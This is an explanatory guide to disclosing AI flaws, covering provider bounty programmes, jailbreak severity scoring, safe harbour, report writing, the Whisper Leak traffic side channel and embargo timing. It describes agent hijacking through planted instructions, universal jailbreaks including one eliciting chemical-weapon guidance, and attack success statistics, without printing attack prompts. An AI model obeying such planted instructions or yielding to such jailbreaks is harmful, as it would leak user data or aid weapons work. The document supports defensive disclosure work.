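Supporters of special rules base their case on how problems are fixed. OpenAI used to argue that problems with a model's behaviour are poorly suited to bounties because they are not standalone flaws that someone can fix directly. Google's explanation, which gave the study its title, was that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features". If so, a software engineer can do little with such a report, and it should go to the people who train models and filters. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation also made up 41% of the recorded incidents involving companies in the sample, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about such content. The incident records rely heavily on news coverage, which probably exaggerates the gap.

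Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute the claim that jailbreaks have no discrete repair. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they argue that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both work with researchers who look for jailbreaks, so they have a stake in the question, but their point is plausible because providers increasingly put separate filters around a model and can update a filter without retraining the model.

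The usual disclosure rules work well enough for flaws in protocols and surrounding software, and special rules would mostly add confusion about where to send a report. But the usual rules work badly for a jailbreak that helps people build weapons. A company applying them could reject the report because no customer loses data, even though the harm to outsiders could be far worse than a data leak. Such findings need a channel with its own severity criteria, and several providers have begun to build one.

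### Where the large providers send reports

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty alongside its existing security bounty. It accepts reports of harmful behaviour that does not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, and OpenAI may move a report from one programme to the other. Much of its scope concerns agents, including cases where an attacker's text hijacks someone else's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. This includes attacks through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools). The programme also covers evasion of account bans and exposure of OpenAI's proprietary information.

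A hijacking attack must work at least half the time to qualify. This rule spares OpenAI's staff from investigating behaviour that appeared once by chance, a common reason for rejection in the study. But it also excludes some dangerous attacks. If an attacker e-mails the same hidden instruction to a thousand people who use agents, a 20% success rate would still mean about 200 victims. A finder with such an attack could look for a more reliable version, or stress the harm and hope for an exception.

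OpenAI excludes ordinary jailbreaks, such as those that produce rude language or information that a search engine would easily find. The lock-picking prompt is out of scope because its answer is easy to find by searching. OpenAI may still reward an unlisted flaw if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It runs separate campaigns for jailbreaks in especially dangerous fields, and researchers must apply to join them. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), for example, asked for a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions on biological and chemical risks.

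The reasoning blocks would have fallen under both of OpenAI's public programmes. The security bounty covers permission to use another account's data, while the safety bounty lists model output that returns proprietary information about reasoning. Green could not produce such output at will, so his report fitted the safety bounty much less well.

Anthropic divides reports by subject. Its security bounty covers infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which can be reported by e-mail. A separate model safety bounty covers universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic defines as techniques that reliably produce forbidden answers whatever the question. Universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats can also be reported through a public form. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services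 to report it to each one separately.

Another programme covers jailbreaks of the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The paid programmes are much stricter. Anthropic's paid programme bars participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's express consent, and OpenAI's puts all prompts and findings under a confidentiality agreement. Joining a bounty may therefore mean giving up the right to set a disclosure deadline, so a researcher who intends to publish should read the terms before submitting anything.

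When Piao and colleagues collected Google's policy in 2025, Google paid for some abuse-related findings through a dedicated programme but excluded jailbreaks, because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and preventing all of them may be impossible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found the exclusion still in place in 2026. They tried the feedback tools in Google's products instead, but got no acknowledgement and saw nowhere to describe a method rather than a single bad answer.

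Microsoft had changed its AI rules more often than any other company in the study, mostly to refine rewards. It published a severity table for AI flaws and described types of attack in some detail. In 2023, Microsoft and Google became the first companies in the sample to accept reports of model extraction, seven years after the first academic attack of that kind.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a researcher outside the closed programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for chemical or biological weapons. This is slightly too strong, at least for biological threats, because Anthropic has a public reporting form. However, having a reporting channel does not guarantee that anyone reads the reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received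 only an automated reply.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Companies that accept jailbreak reports need a way to rank them, and so far each has mostly used its own. The lack of a common scale became a political problem in June 2026. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recounts that US officials heard within days of Fable 5's release that researchers at Amazon and elsewhere had jailbroken it. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic shut off all public access. When Anthropic restored access, it published a draft severity scale so that companies and governments could discuss jailbreaks in the same terms.

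In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a similar draft called the Jailbreak Rating Framework. It applies only to safeguards against cyberattacks. Business Standard's *Explained* gives 21 December as the closing date for comments, and the Forum advises against relying on the framework before then. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four components, each scored from zero to three:

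- **Capability gain** compares the jailbroken model with what attackers can already get elsewhere. Zero means no improvement, and three means the model performs about as well as one without safeguards.
- **Capability scope** is zero if the jailbreak works for one action or target only, and three if it works unchanged for at least two unrelated kinds of attack.
- **Ease of deployment** is zero if an expert must steer the model throughout, and three if a novice can start an automated attack with little effort.
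- **Ease of discovery** is zero if finding the technique takes great expense or special access, and three if anyone can look it up.

Capability gain and scope make up the severity score, and the other two make up likelihood. The framework adds them to get a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how much the other scores can change that rating.

Suppose someone publicly posts a prompt that gets a model to search websites for security flaws, which its safeguards should have prevented. If free scanning tools find the same flaws, the capability gain is zero. The prompt would score three for discovery because it is public, but the jailbreak is not serious because it provides only what is already freely available. Now suppose the model also finds flaws that usually take an expert, though less reliably than it would without safeguards. The capability gain might then be two.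 If the prompt works unchanged for writing malware, scope is three and the severity score is five. If the user has to correct the model often, deployment might be one, which is added to the three for discovery to give a likelihood score of four. Reasonable assessors could disagree about the scores for capability gain and deployment.

The comparison with existing tools also means that a rating can go out of date. Anthropic's draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible for deciding what to fix first but makes ratings from different years hard to compare.

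A shared scale leaves open who does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that providers grade reports about their own models and have a reason to score them low, since a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. They propose an appeal to an independent expert. The scale does not apply to the exported conversation or the shared cache. These are ordinary security flaws, which a company can rate with CVSS, the software industry's existing scoring system.

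### Permission to test

Testing may break the provider's rules or the law even when the finding fits a programme's scope. Looking for jailbreaks usually means asking for forbidden content, which breaches the usage policy and may get the researcher's account banned. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening such bans. Testing whether one account can read another's data involves no forbidden content but looks more like a break-in. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation.

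As CyberScoop reports, the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy applies to federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue. It was also unclear how far "security research" included tests for bias, dangerous answers and other unwanted behaviour in AI systems.

HackerOne (2026), whose platform hosts many companies' bounties, tried to close this gap in January with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that authorises researchers to test AI systems in good faith and gives them legal protection when they do. It supplements the company's 2022 Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which was written for traditional software (Help Net Security, *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*). HackerOne argues that organisations need to make such statements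 because the law is unclear, including on when a researcher's access to personal data counts as a data breach.

The promise binds only the organisation that makes it. HackerOne cannot authorise tests on a provider that has not adopted the statement, so a finder has to check each programme separately. For instance, the record of a disclosure programme that Anthropic has since moved into its bounty lists the Gold Standard protection as active, but the field for the AI protection is empty. This may only mean that nobody filled it in. Among the policies Piao and colleagues studied, 67% of those that mentioned AI had some safe harbour clause, compared with 18% of the others.

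A provider also cannot give permission on behalf of anyone else. An agent may connect to a calendar, a shop or a code repository run by another company, and OpenAI's rules for MCP tests require researchers to follow those companies' terms as well. A customer whose data a researcher reads has made no promise either. The researcher in the first invented example avoided this problem by owning both accounts, and should also have filled the exported conversation with made-up data.

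Whether a researcher acted in good faith can be disputed. HackerOne does not count research done for extortion as good faith, so a finder should never make silence conditional on payment. It advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct before they start. Anthropic generally presumes that people who follow its guidelines are acting in good faith, but it reserves the final decision. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a programme's safe harbour may not clearly cover searching for jailbreaks when they are outside its scope. A researcher who wants to test for jailbreaks under such a programme should first get written permission and ask whether it rules out account suspension as well as legal action.

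## Writing the report and dealing with several providers

The first person to read a report is usually a triager, who decides which reports reach an engineer. Many reports are mistaken or fraudulent, and a triager may have only a few minutes for each. A good report lets the triager see the flaw happen and identifies where the engineers should look in their own records.

### What goes into a report

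OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers the flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software, not the reports it receives. OpenAI's reports typically contain a summary of the impact, the affected versions, and steps to reproduce the flaw or a proof of concept. Where feasible, OpenAI adds an aid such as a Docker image, a packaged copy of the environment in which the flaw appears. A security engineer reviews every report before it goes out, and if an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer reviews the report.

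Part of this standard does not apply to hosted models, because an outsider cannot put the provider's model in a Docker image and often cannot tell which version answered. Instead, the finder has to record the circumstances of each request so that the provider can look it up. The table shows what a report might contain for the invented chat service that lets one account load a conversation exported from another.

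| Item | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Property that fails | Confidentiality and authorisation: account B can read a conversation that belongs to account A |
| System | Exact model name as the service returned it, website or API, app version, type of account, country |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:05 to 14:40 UTC |
| Request logs | The identifier of each request, with the full request and answer, access keys removed |
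| Script | Exports a conversation containing a random eight-digit number from A, loads it into B, and asks B for the number |
| Control | Asks B for the number without loading the file |
| Trials | Correct number in 20 of 20 attempts with the file and 0 of 20 without |
| Impact | Anyone who obtains a customer's exported file can learn what it contains |
| Proposed repair | Compare the owner recorded in the file with the account that loads it |
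| Intended publication | 1 June 2026, in a conference paper |

Few reporting forms have fields for all of this. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 forms for reporting AI flaws and found that they had between 7 and 53 fields. Most had a field only for the model's name or left further details to a free-text box. Developers told the researchers they also need the version, the access channel and the location. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, an API or another company's product. The finder should supply these details even if the form has no field for them.

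Times and request identifiers matter more here than in a report on ordinary software, because the script may have stopped working by the time an engineer tries it. The engineer can use an identifier to look up what the server did at the time of the request. A time without a time zone can send the engineer to the wrong hours of the log. The finder should also keep complete copies of the requests and responses, because the provider may delete its logs after a while and may never have stored anything for customers who opted out of data retention.

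The script should do one thing, use only the finder's own accounts, and stop after a set number of requests. The finder should send it with the first message. Green sent OpenAI his scripts only after the company had failed to reproduce his replays.

A control is a run that should fail if the finder's explanation is right. The example uses eight random digits because the model in account B has almost no chance of guessing them during the control. If the exported conversation had instead mentioned a patient's allergy to penicillin, the model might have guessed it, since that allergy is common. A second useful control is to change one character of the exported file and load it again. If the service rejects the altered file, it checks the signature, and the engineers can concentrate on the missing ownership check.

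In the impact section, the finder should separate what happened from what might follow. In the example, account B read a conversation from account A, and both belonged to the finder. The finder can safely infer that a stranger could do the same with a stolen file. Any estimate of how often such files get stolen is a guess, and the finder should label it as one or leave it out. The proposed repair may be wrong, because the finder cannot see the provider's code, but it shows the triager that the problem has a specific fix.

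Of the forms that Longpre and colleagues compared, only CERT/CC's and Google's include a question about whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to. Recipients called this information critical for deciding what to handle first, so it belongs in the first message. OpenAI sets no fixed disclosure dates when it reports flaws to other software makers. It usually publishes only with the maker's consent, but it reserves the right to publish without it, for instance when the maker does not respond or attackers are already using the flaw. An outside researcher with a paper to publish will usually want a fixed date.

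Some evidence should not go into a report. If an image model produces sexual images of children, possessing or sending them may be a crime even for someone reporting the flaw. Few of the forms warn about this. Google directs researchers to a separate route for illegal content.

### Proving that an attack works more than half the time

The exported conversation either loads or does not, so 20 successes in 20 attempts are enough evidence. Attacks on a model's behaviour succeed only some of the time, so the number of trials matters, especially under a rule like OpenAI's, which requires a hijacking attack to work at least half the time.

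Suppose an attack succeeds in 14 of 20 trials. The observed rate is 70%, but another 20 trials would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small numbers of trials:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of trials, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 20, the interval is (0.796 ± 0.223) / 1.192, or about 48% to 85%. With 15 successes instead of 14, it is about 53% to 89%, which no longer includes 50%.

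An attack with a true rate of one half succeeds 10 times in 20 on average, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.24. The interval excludes one half when the result is more than 1.96 standard deviations, or about 4.4 successes, from 10. Going from 14 successes to 15 crosses that threshold, because it moves the result from 4 above the average to 5 above.

A triager who sees 14 successes out of 20 may therefore suspect that the attack works about half the time or slightly less, and that the finder was lucky. An attack with a true rate of one half produces 14 or more successes in about 6% of such experiments. If the triager checks the result by running the script ten times, an attack with that true rate would succeed four times or fewer in about 38% of checks, which would make the report look wrong. This doesn't mean that the attack falls below the threshold, since 70% is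 still the best single estimate.

The remedy is to run more trials. If the true rate is 70%, a finder who runs 20 trials has only about a 42% chance of getting the 15 successes needed to rule out a rate of 50%. With 50 trials, the finder needs 32 successes and has about an 86% chance of getting them. Getting 35 successes in 50 trials gives an interval of roughly 56% to 81%.

More trials do not help if the finder chooses which attack to report by its results. If a finder tries ten wordings of the same attack 20 times each, and each has a true success rate of one half, there is about a 45% chance that at least one succeeds 14 times or more. Reporting only that one would overstate the attack's success rate. The finder should pick a wording first, then run a fresh set of trials and count them all, including the failures. Spreading these trials over several days also helps, because 50 attempts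 in one afternoon may all reach the same temporary version of the model.

### Whisper Leak and its many providers

Disclosure is harder when a flaw affects a whole industry. Chat services usually stream their answers, sending a few words at a time as the model produces them. Encryption hides the words, but someone watching the network can still see the size and timing of the data packets. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed in *Whisper Leak* that these patterns can reveal the topic of a conversation. The observer could be an internet provider, a government or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network.

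McDonald and Bar Or sent 28 models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of traffic apart. On a measure of how well a classifier finds the target conversations without raising false alarms, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. For those 17 models, they estimated that if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, an observer could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

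They acknowledge that the last estimate needs caution. A test with fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions cannot rule out a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, and even at that rate only about one alarm in six would be correct. But the leak itself is well established, and it is serious for people who discuss forbidden subjects under a hostile government.

McDonald and Bar Or, who both worked at Microsoft, began notifying providers in June 2025 with help from the company's security response centre. They report notifying 28 providers, but their results cover 28 models on about eleven companies' services. The figure may be a mistake, or they may have notified companies whose services they had not tested. OpenAI and xAI fixed their services in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined, for reasons the researchers do not specify, and several never answered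 despite repeated follow-ups. The researchers published in November.

The repairs reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. When McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding on a model hosted by Microsoft, the classifier's score fell from 97.5% to 92.9%. They judged that the padding probably removed the practical risk under current techniques but warned that better attacks could change that.

Telling all the providers at about the same time was sensible. A company that hears months after its competitors has less time to fix the flaw before publication, which puts its customers at greater risk. The drawback is that more people know the secret, and any of them can leak it, deliberately or not.

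A repair can also reveal the flaw. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, explains that OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation" to its streamed answers and filled it with random text of varying length. This hid the true size of each piece of the answer. But any customer could see the field, and by 12 September it was also visible in the public code of OpenAI's software for developers. An engineer who noticed it could work out that the length of streamed messages had been leaking information, and could then test other companies' services. Microsoft did not finish its own repair until October. Mistral's field has a similar effect, but its name, "p", reveals less about its purpose.

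In this case the early repair probably revealed little. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that packet sizes revealed the token lengths in answers from many companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Cloudflare had added random padding to its AI products in March of that year. An outsider who saw OpenAI's new field could easily have taken it for a late response to the older attack. The risk is greater when the weakness is new, and greatest when the repair is an error message that names the missing check.

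A finder can reduce this risk by telling each provider that others are affected and asking for notice before any visible change goes live. The finder can then warn the slower providers or ask the fast one to make a less conspicuous change. It would be wrong to ask a provider to leave its customers exposed for months while competitors catch up. If a visible repair reveals the flaw, the common publication date may have to move earlier.

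Refusals call for a different decision, because waiting longer will not help the customers of a company that has decided to do nothing. In this case, publication let those customers protect themselves to some extent. Microsoft suggests using a VPN (a service that sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel), turning off streaming, and avoiding sensitive subjects on untrusted networks. But the paper names only the four companies that made repairs and does not say which of the others refused and which stayed silent, so the other companies' customers could not tell whether a repair was still coming.

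### Reports that go unanswered

Microsoft's researchers had the company's security response centre behind them and still met silence. A researcher working alone has less to draw on. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, records his attempts to report a jailbreak to three providers:

- He wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, and received no meaningful feedback. He then wrote to individual researchers whose addresses he found on Anthropic's papers. One replied, took a detailed report and promised to pass it on.
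- He used OpenAI's form for reporting content on 20 May. Staff replied within days, and he sent them a full transcript. They told him that they had forwarded his findings to the responsible teams.
- He reported the jailbreak to Google twice on 20 May through the feedback tool in Gemini, with details and screenshots. He received no reply.

This is one person's account of one finding, and silence does not prove that nobody acted on it. But the account does show that the outcome can depend on things a finder cannot control. Anthropic gives e-mail as the route for reporting jailbreaks outside its bounties, so Rivasseau had not obviously chosen the wrong channel. The channel that worked was OpenAI's form for general complaints about content.

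A finder who gets no answer should first assume that the report was lost or misdirected. The first message can ask for an acknowledgement by a set date, and the finder can send a reminder through a second channel, such as the company's security address. Writing to individual employees may work, as it did for Rivasseau, but it sends details of an unfixed flaw to people who may have no secure way to handle them. It is better to ask employees only who handles such reports, and then send the details to that contact. The finder should also keep a dated record of each attempt for anyone who takes over the case.

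### Bringing in a coordinator

If reminders fail, or if the flaw affects more companies than the finder can reach, a coordinator can take over some of the work. When OpenAI itself reports a flaw, its policy says it may pass information to national response teams or to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, without the maker's consent. CERT/CC takes reports about any company's system and lets reporters stay anonymous. Its form has 13 required fields, compared with 4 on OpenAI's security form and 5 on Anthropic's, but a well-documented report will already contain most of the answers.

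CERT/CC is part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which set up a response team for AI security, AISIRT, in 2023. Reports to AISIRT go through the same CERT/CC form. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes the procedure for reports submitted through FLARE-AI, a newer reporting website. These reports enter VINCE, CERT/CC's case management platform. Experts from CERT/CC and AISIRT review them and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that have built the model into their own products. CERT/CC can also publish a note about the flaw and give it a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.

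CERT/CC's search for other affected companies is probably the most valuable part of its help. A finder may have tested one chatbot without knowing that a dozen products use the same model or make the same mistake. Providers are also less likely to ignore CERT/CC than an unknown researcher, but it cannot make them fix anything. It may be less useful for jailbreaks because, as Rivasseau notes, they do not receive CVE numbers.

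A finder who hands over a case also accepts another organisation's timetable. CERT/CC's usual 45 days may run out before the date the finder has promised to a provider, so the finder should mention any such promise when submitting the report. CERT/CC does not claim that its rules fit every case. Its *Why this guide* says that nearly three decades of coordination have shown no single right answer to many disputes about disclosure.

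### One report for many recipients

Many AI researchers do not know that coordinators exist, so they cannot ask one for help. Longpre and colleagues heard this repeatedly when they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw, so the finder has to notify each company separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that filling in the forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

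Participants at a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI called for standardised flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies, and better infrastructure for sharing information about flaws. The workshop led to the paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). FLARE-AI is an attempt to build that infrastructure. A finder using the site first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the site directs the finder to the proper authorities and does not accept the material.

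For everything else, the site shows only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are required and about 30 are available. The site then produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests developers, coordinators and incident databases to send it to. By default the site stores nothing, and finders can also download the report and send it themselves.

The experts disagreed about how long the form should be. Finders wanted a short one, because long forms discourage reporting, while recipients wanted enough detail to act on. Requiring six fields is a reasonable compromise for getting people to report. But those six answers alone may not be enough for an engineer to reproduce the problem, so the optional fields are worth filling in when the flaw is serious.

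It is still unclear how much FLARE-AI will help. When it launched in July 2026, Zhu and colleagues called it a demo and said that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it directly. Its developers have tested the form with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Sending a report widely increases the risk of a leak. If a flaw is unrepaired, the finder should send the report only to recipients who can fix it or coordinate the repair, and submit it to public incident databases only after publication.

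European law is giving companies more reason to handle reports properly. According to Longpre and colleagues, the Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a process for coordinated disclosure, the NIS 2 Directive requires the same of operators of critical infrastructure, and the AI Act requires companies to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must be able to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy.

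These duties fall on companies, not on the people who report flaws to them. The Cyber Resilience Act also covers products, and a model that customers reach only through an API does not fit neatly into that category. FLARE-AI does not prepare the official notifications, so a company that receives a report through it still has to file its own. For the finder, these duties mainly mean that the date of the first report and any evidence of attacks should be easy to find, because the company may have only a day to decide whether it must notify anyone.

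## Setting the length of an embargo when others can find the flaw

An embargo allows time to repair a flaw, but users get no warning if someone else finds it in the meantime. In November 2026, Anthropic and Google's Project Zero announced much shorter deadlines for the flaws they report, because they believe AI models have made rediscovery more common.

### A simple model

The simplest model assumes that someone else is equally likely to find the flaw on every day of the embargo. If rediscovery takes *m* days on average, the chance that it happens during an embargo of *T* days is

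*P* = 1 − exp(−*T*/*m*)

With *m* = 30 days, the chance is 37% for an embargo of 14 days, 63% for 30 days and 95% for 90 days. If the chance over 90 days is 10%, then *m* is about 854 days, and the chance over 30 days is about 3.5%.

How early the rediscovery happens also matters. The expected number of days during the embargo on which someone else knows of the flaw is *T* − *mP*. With *m* = 30, that is 61 days of a 90-day embargo and 11 days of a 30-day one. With *m* = 854, it is less than five days even for the 90-day embargo.

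These figures make a short embargo look better than it is because they ignore the time needed for repair. Suppose the repair takes 60 days whatever the finder does, and the finder can publish on day 30 or wait for the repair. With *m* = 30, users are exposed to someone who knows of the flaw for an average of 34 days if the finder waits and 41 days if the finder publishes on day 30. With *m* = 854, the averages are 2 days and 30 days. Publishing before the repair is therefore clearly harmful when rediscovery is rare. When rediscovery is quick, the benefit of warning users might outweigh the added exposure, provided that they can act on the warning. However, each day of exposure is more dangerous after publication, because every attacker then knows of the flaw, not just one or two. A deadline helps mainly by making the provider finish the repair sooner.

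The formula also includes rediscoveries by honest researchers. If only one in ten people who find the flaw would misuse it, the mean time to a hostile rediscovery is ten times as long. With *m* = 30, the chance of a hostile rediscovery within 90 days falls from 95% to 26%. Nobody knows the real proportion, because attackers don't report what they find.

### Where the assumptions fail

Better tools change the chance of rediscovery. In Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), researchers gave Claude models the source code of unpatched versions of four open-source projects, which together contained 21 known bugs. Each model had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 test inputs per run. A bug counted as found if an input produced different results in the patched and unpatched versions. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover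 previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five, and Mythos 5.2 found 15.

Part of this improvement may be memory. When asked about the bugs without seeing the code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024. Nine of the 21 bugs went unrecognised by every model. The same three models found zero, one and five of those nine, so the trend remains but rests on very few bugs. The trend still means that a flaw nobody has found for years may become easy to find the day a new model comes out.

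Discoveries are also correlated. Two people who give the same code to the same model have a good chance of getting the same answer. The finder's discovery is evidence about what others will find. If the finder noticed the flaw because of a new tool or API feature, others have it too, and the danger may be greatest in the first few weeks. That would favour a quick temporary fix over a shorter deadline alone.

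The last assumption is that nobody gives a hint. If the rate of rediscovery changes during the embargo, the exponent becomes the sum of the days in each period divided by that period's *m*. Suppose *m* is 300 days for the first 20 days, and then another provider makes a visible repair that reduces it to 10 days. The chance of rediscovery by day 30 is 1 − exp(−20/300 − 10/10), or 66%, compared with under 10% without the hint.

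### How often rediscovery happens

Three studies that predate current AI models tried to measure rediscovery and got very different results. Andy Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) used the credits in Microsoft's security bulletins, which name the people who reported each flaw. Just under 8% of the flaws had more than one independent finder. That figure is probably too low, since the credits leave out anyone who found a flaw and kept it secret.

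In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 flaws that a private group had found and kept for its own exploits. About 5.7% of these flaws became public through someone else's work within a year. At a constant rate, that would be 1.4% within 90 days.

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated a much higher rate, with 15% to 20% of flaws having a second finder within a year. They counted duplicate reports in developers' records of more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. For Android alone, about 14% had a second finder within 60 days and 20% within 90.

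The two 2017 studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws found by skilled specialists who had good reason to look where others did not, and their data would not show whether a second group had found the same flaw and also kept it secret. Herr and colleagues studied products that attract many bounty hunters, who search in the same places. A flaw found with a few ordinary requests to a popular AI service is more like the ones Herr and colleagues studied.

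The Android figures also show that assuming a constant rate can mislead. A rate that gives 14% at 60 days would give about 26% at 120 days, but Herr and colleagues found only slightly more than 21%. One explanation is that people find the easy flaws quickly and the difficult ones remain. Another is that duplicate reports stop once the developers have repaired a flaw, in which case the data are weak evidence of what would have happened in a longer embargo.

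Newer but less systematic evidence suggests that rediscovery has increased. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that the company's bounty programme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Google doesn't give the total number of reports, so it is unclear how much the share of duplicates rose. Duplicates could increase because more people are sending reports, even if each person is no better at finding flaws. A provider's users face the extra risk either way, because *m* depends on both the number of people searching and their tools.

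Other records show overlap but don't give a rate. Penetration testers checked 97 serious findings from Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects, and 11 duplicated known issues or other findings, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). VulnCheck, a security company, found several cases in Anthropic's public records where a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report. In one case involving OpenSSL, another company, AISLE, had found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

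A study by the security company Echo seems to suggest the opposite. It had three models from different companies examine the same three software libraries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that 100 of the 121 issues were each found by only one model, and only one issue was found by all three. But each model ran only once. If every run had a 10% chance of finding any given flaw, about 90% of the flaws found in three runs would be found by only one run, which is close to Echo's 83%. Thirty such runs would still have a 96% chance of finding a given flaw. Echo's result therefore shows that one search misses a lot, which is a problem for a defender who searches once, but it does not show that a flaw will stay hidden from many searchers. Most of the 121 issues were also unconfirmed, and false alarms would naturally differ between models.

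None of these sources gives a value of *m* for AI services. A finder who quotes a precise chance of rediscovery is guessing.

### The shorter deadlines of 2026 and after

*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced on 13 November that Project Zero would publish every flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it. The period is now 90 days and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The previous rule, described in Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, gave vendors 90 days to produce a patch and users another 30 days to install it. The table shows the day of publication under each rule.

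| Vendor's patch arrives | 90+30 rule | 90-day rule | 60-day rule | 30-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, before the patch |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, before the patch | Day 30, before the patch |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

Until 2028, a vendor that patches on day 20 therefore gets a longer embargo than it did under the old rule. Silvanovich argues that the separate 30 days after a patch no longer protect anyone, because attackers with AI models can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. With a fixed date, Project Zero also avoids arguing about whether each flaw counts as repaired. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year.

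Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports to most often before settling on the schedule. They warned that cutting the deadline immediately would expose unrepaired flaws to attackers while companies were still improving their procedures. They also said a harsh deadline could make companies fix a minor flaw before a worse one reported by someone else, and that companies unable to meet it might stop trying. Project Zero chose the gradual schedule in response. It still allows early publication if a vendor asks for it or if someone else has made the details public, and it may grant rare exceptions for hardware.

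Anthropic is moving to shorter deadlines. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws that the company reports from 1 January 2027, and 45 days for other flaws reported from that date. A maintainer (someone responsible for an open-source project) who is making progress can get another 14 days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline is seven days, which can be extended by another seven. Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before it publishes full technical details.

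Anthropic's reasons appear in a post of 16 November. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the company as saying that "we are seeing a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery", but the quoted passages give no figure. Anthropic also argues that models can now help write fixes. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic will negotiate a separate timetable for flaws that require changes to a technical specification. These deadlines apply to flaws Anthropic reports to others, and generally not to flaws that outsiders report in Claude.

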